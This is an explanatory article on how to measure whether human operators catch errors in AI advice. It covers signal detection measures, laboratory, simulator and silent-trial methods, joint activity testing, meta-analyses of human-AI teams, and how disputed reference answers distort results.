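The better operator in the opening example rejected 60% of the wrong advice and 2% of the right advice, which gives a *d*′ of about 2.3 and a *c* of about 0.9. A *d*′ of zero would mean the operator rejected right and wrong advice equally often. A positive *c* means the operator leans towards accepting advice. The other operator, who rejected 4% of the right advice, has a *d*′ of 2.0 and a *c* of 0.75, and so was worse at telling right advice from wrong and more inclined to reject advice.

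If *d*′ is low, operators need better evidence or more skill, so the designer might add raw data to the display or change the training. If *d*′ is adequate but *c* is badly placed, operators can tell the system's errors from its correct outputs but reject outputs too rarely or too often. The cause may be incentives, such as a requirement to justify every rejection in writing.

A low *d*′ may mean that the relevant cues were not accessible, observable and timely, or that the operator was unable to notice them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes this distinction. Testers can separate the two causes by giving some operators the missing information. If those operators' *d*′ rises, the display had not given them the cues they needed.

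There is also a best value for the criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, gives the standard rule. Leaving aside any rewards for correct decisions, an operator should reject advice when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right, where

*β* = (share of advice that is right / share that is wrong) × (cost of rejecting right advice / cost of accepting wrong advice)

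If the system is 95% accurate and both kinds of wrong decision do equal harm, *β* is 19. If the evidence also follows normal curves of equal width, the best *c* is the natural logarithm of *β* divided by *d*′, or about 1.28 for the better operator. At that setting, the operator would reject only 45% of the wrong advice and less than 1% of the right advice, and would make about 35 wrong decisions instead of 39. If accepting wrong advice did five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the best *c* would be about 0.58, and the same operator should reject 72% of the wrong advice and 4% of the right advice. A target such as "catch 60% of errors" is therefore meaningless until someone has stated how much harm each kind of wrong decision does.

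In a small test, an operator may reject none of 50 correct recommendations. *F* is then zero, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of correct recommendations, so that 0 out of 50 becomes 0.5 out of 51, or about 1%.

### When equal accuracy hides a change

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare ways of presenting advice. They gave 290 online participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The simulated assistance came from stored GPT-4 outputs and was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw a recommendation, some saw a recommendation with extra material, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. A control group had no assistance.

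Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence than the control group to say a theme was present (*c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower). The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group in *c* (a difference of 0.09), but it took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. Needing less evidence leads to fewer misses but more false alarms, which in a search for suspects would mean more false accusations.

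The "signal" in this experiment was a theme in the words, not an error by the AI, so the results don't show how many of the AI's errors people caught. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, which is too strong because their participants were members of the public, some of whom knew more than others about this kind of puzzle.

A shift in the criterion can be appropriate. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best operator uses two criteria, demanding less evidence of a problem when the system has raised an alert than when it has not. Ignoring a good system's alerts would waste information. To call a shift excessive, researchers have to compare it with the shift that the system's accuracy would justify.

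### From the laboratory to live work

The same measures can be used in settings of very different realism.

| Method | What it measures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task | Effects of a single design feature | Novices with little at stake |
| Reader study | Professionals' decisions on many known cases | Someone has already selected the images |
| Simulator trial | Noticing and correcting under time pressure | Few operators and few errors |
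| Silent trial | The model's errors on local, live cases | Nobody responds to the advice |
| Monitoring in service | Overrides, delays and outcomes in real use | Errors that operators accept can stay hidden |

One laboratory example is the FAA experiment mentioned earlier, described in *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017). The 16 novice participants had four minutes to reroute five flights around a storm, using a tool with two algorithms, while also reporting overloaded sectors and sorting messages. The recommendations usually included the best available route when the tool was reliable, and never did when it was unreliable. Half the participants had the extra training on which algorithm suited which flights.

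Participants who had that extra training scored significantly higher when the side tasks were heavy (*p* = 0.01), but not when they were light (*p* = 0.70). Unreliable advice also did the most harm under a heavy workload, because people with lighter side tasks had time to look up other routes and make up for the tool's weakness. A test with only light side tasks would have missed the benefit of the training and most of the harm from the unreliable tool.

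The results also give little support to the FAA handbook's advice to show several options when a tool is unreliable. One recommendation worked better than three with the reliable tool, but there was no significant difference with the unreliable one. Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about catching errors. The errors were mild, since the "bad" recommendations were mostly the second- or third-best of six safe routes. Participants also saw how good the tool's suggestions had been after every scenario, and traffic managers seldom get such prompt feedback.

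In a reader study, professionals judge stored cases, such as scans, with and without the system. Most of the medical experiments described earlier are reader studies. They can cover many cases with known answers, but they begin after someone has chosen what to show. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that in live ultrasound the operator chooses the images the AI receives. A hurried operator could therefore cause the system's error by scanning badly and then fail to notice it. Li and Wang also warn against treating a reader study's estimates as outcomes. One system ranked malignant nodules above benign ones more accurately than radiologists did, but the reported reduction in biopsies was simulated.

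Simulator trials with licensed operators come closer to the pressure of real work, and they can measure whether a pilot or controller completes the whole correction in the time available. But the trials are small. *Decision support automation research in the en route air traffic control environment*, an FAA study, used 16 certified controllers, and the SafeOPS simulation had five. If 16 controllers each meet three seeded errors, the trial produces 48 chances to catch an error.

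### Silent trials and monitoring in service

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but staff don't see its output. This protects patients and passengers from its mistakes and shows whether the model still works with local equipment and staff. Even small changes can matter. In a study that Li and Wang review, a model scored images of the same 100 thyroid slides taken with a scanner and with a smartphone. Its chance of scoring a malignant slide above a benign one fell from 98% with the scanner to 90% with the smartphone.

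DIHI, Duke University's institute for health innovation, similarly validated a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. It validated the model's output over all of 2024, before the system went live in May 2025.

A silent trial, in which staff work without seeing the system's advice, can show which of its errors they have a fair chance of catching, but not whether they would catch them when they can see the advice. Suppose the system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 silent cases, and staff get 35 of those 50 right. If the same staff later catch only 20 of 50 similar errors with the advice, it has probably led them to get about 15 cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The silent trial also gives testers realistic errors to plant in a simulator.

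Once a system is in use, the easiest thing to record is how often operators override it. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI at the bedside, recommends tracking near-misses and signs of alert fatigue as well. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, another nursing review, suggests measuring response times, workload and alert burden alongside patient outcomes. In eight of the ten studies of AI-enabled care it examined, nurses stood between the model's output and the action that followed, so a trial that measured only patient outcomes could easily miss where an error got through.

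Override records leave out the errors that operators accepted, so someone also has to audit a random sample of the accepted advice. For the better operator in the opening example, an audit of 200 accepted recommendations would find about four errors. The catch rate estimated from this audit would be roughly right, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Small audits are therefore useful for finding examples of errors, but they give a poor measure of how many errors operators miss.

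Seeding errors into live work would give better estimates of how often operators catch them, but the software would have to withdraw each false recommendation before anyone acted on it. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of bags, but a false diversion recommendation during a real emergency would be much harder to justify.

### Joint activity testing

Joint activity testing measures how people and a system perform together across cases where the system does well, badly and in between. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University have used it since 2020, mostly in projects with 20 to 30 participants. Their largest study, published in 2025, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses.

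Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's prediction of an emergency as a percentage, its annotations of relevant data, both or neither. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

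In an AI Frontiers article about their own work, the researchers report that participants were 53% to 67% better at separating emergencies from other cases with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate. When the predictions were most misleading, participants were 96% to 120% worse than without AI. A 100% drop means they no longer separated the two groups, and a larger drop means they worried more about the non-emergencies than the emergencies.

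Annotations made little difference once people saw a prediction, even when the annotated data contradicted it. In Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The algorithm struggled with some cases that people found easy on their own, and when it showed them a misleading prediction, they got those cases wrong too.

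An average would have hidden this. Suppose the AI were at its best in nine cases out of ten and at its most misleading in the tenth. With the midpoints of the two ranges, the average change would be 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, an improvement of about 43%. A hospital that saw only that figure would not know that its nurses could no longer recognise an emergency in one case out of ten. The method's developers therefore want testers to report results separately for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance.

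The result doesn't show how often such failures would happen on a ward, which depends on how often the AI is badly wrong. Most of the participants were also students, and only 12 were licensed nurses. The researchers say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, though radiologists' experience clearly helped in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The main objection to the method is that it takes expertise to plan and costs far more than running a model on a stored set of cases.

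### Can a checklist stand in for a test?

Regulators and buyers would like a cheaper way to test oversight than running experiments. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which need a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings.

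*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, is a detailed example of the first approach. It sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness. They go beyond what a regulator would ask for and cover matters such as staff competence and well-being, which can indirectly affect whether people detect AI errors. EUROCONTROL applied the requirements to three prototypes. One directs a startled pilot to the instruments that matter, another helps a crew choose a new destination, and the third takes over routine tasks in a remote control tower unless the controller vetoes them.

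The early applications suggest that the requirements are acceptable to design teams and suit prototypes at different stages. A checklist can reveal a missing function before anyone builds a simulator scenario, but it doesn't establish that a controller will veto the right actions. It makes sense to use the requirements first to find likely weak points, and then to seed errors at those points in simulations with licensed pilots and controllers, which the same project can already run.

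### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI was the stronger partner, but the combination tended to beat both when the person was stronger. Compared with the better of the two alone, combinations did worse at making decisions and better at creating content.

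That result is less certain than it sounds. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis showed no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

Two years later, the same team repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers, and will keep adding new studies. By 26 October 2026, the analysis had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35), so more capable models have evidently not solved the problem.

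The second comparison rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. It is also harsh, because experimenters pick the better performer after seeing the scores, and when two noisy scores are close, the higher one is partly luck. This could explain some of the shortfall, though probably not all of it. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular cockpit or clinic.

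People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. People also improved more over working alone when the AI explained its output, though crowd workers improved less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The meta-analyses measure how well people and AI perform together, which is only indirect evidence of whether people catch the AI's errors. A combination can perform worse than the AI alone because people accept its errors or because they reject its good advice, and a single score doesn't distinguish between the two. Even when the AI alone does better on average, a hospital may have reason to keep the doctor, who could stop a few disastrous mistakes that have little effect on a mean score. The newer analysis also excludes simple predictive models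 and simulated advice, and so leaves out many of the systems that pilots and nurses use today.

### How often to seed errors

Frequent seeded errors make operators more alert, so a test can overstate how many errors they would catch in live work. Rarer errors are more realistic but require many more cases. Collecting responses to 60 seeded errors takes 300 cases if one in five contains an error, and 3,000 if one in 50 does. One compromise is to give each operator a long run of good advice with a single error near the end. This measures how operators respond to the first failure, which is often the one that matters, but getting 60 responses requires 60 operators. Another compromise is to run the test at two or three error rates. If operators catch a steadily smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, they probably catch an even smaller share in live work.

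### How many trials are enough?

If operators miss none of 60 seeded errors, their true miss rate could still be close to 5%. With a miss rate *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At *m* = 4.9% and *n* = 60, that chance is about 5%, the usual limit for ruling a value out. After a perfect score, the highest plausible miss rate is approximately 3/*n*.

| Seeded errors, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
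|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These figures assume that every trial is independent. If six operators each see ten errors, the trials are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's responses, the 60 trials provide only about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the highest plausible miss rate rises to roughly 13%.

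Measuring unnecessary rejections can be harder still. If a system is 95% accurate and an operator catches 60% of its errors, the operator has to reject less than about 3.2% of its correct advice to reduce errors overall. Suppose a test includes 300 pieces of correct advice and the operator rejects six, or 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the test can't establish whether this operator reduces errors or adds to them. Many experiments focus on wrong advice and include far too little correct advice to measure this rate well.

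### When nobody is sure of the right answer

All of these measures require someone to judge which advice was wrong. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, shows how uncertain that judgment can be with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The diagnosis normally requires plasma cells of a single abnormal line to make up at least 10% of the marrow, but experienced specialists disagree about what counts as a plasma cell. Developers often settle such disputes by majority vote, which gives borderline cells a definite label. A score of 94% against those labels shows only that the model agrees with the majority 94% of the time.

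Even a few wrong reference answers can badly distort a measurement of error detection. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two answers, and 950 are right. If a random 3% of the reference answers are wrong, 28 or 29 correct recommendations will be marked as errors, along with 48 or 49 that are actually wrong, so more than a third of the apparent errors will be correct advice. An operator who rejects 60% of the wrong advice and 2% of the right advice will then appear to catch only 39% of errors, and some of the operator's correct judgements will be counted as mistakes.

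Some cases have no reference answer. Doctors don't operate on every thyroid nodule, so the ones they leave alone have no tissue result to check against. Li and Wang call this partial verification. It is a particular problem when monitoring a system in service, because the operator's decision determines which cases get checked.

Langer and colleagues extend signal detection to unfair outputs, but fairness is more contentious, so testers first have to choose a standard. An overseer with a different standard will seem to miss errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is also hard to prove legally that automation bias distorted a decision if the correct outcome is unknown or changes over time. It describes expert testimony as the only workable kind of proof for now.

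Experts sometimes disagree about whether the system made an error, so testers can have several experts judge each case separately, then report how far the experts agreed. Testers can also insert errors that no one would dispute, such as a runway length that doesn't match the airport's chart. Scores on these inserted errors are trustworthy, but they only measure how well operators catch clear-cut errors. An operator who spots every wrong runway length may do much worse at judging whether a borderline cell is abnormal. For borderline cases, the fairest test may be whether operators ask for a second opinion as often as the experts disagree.
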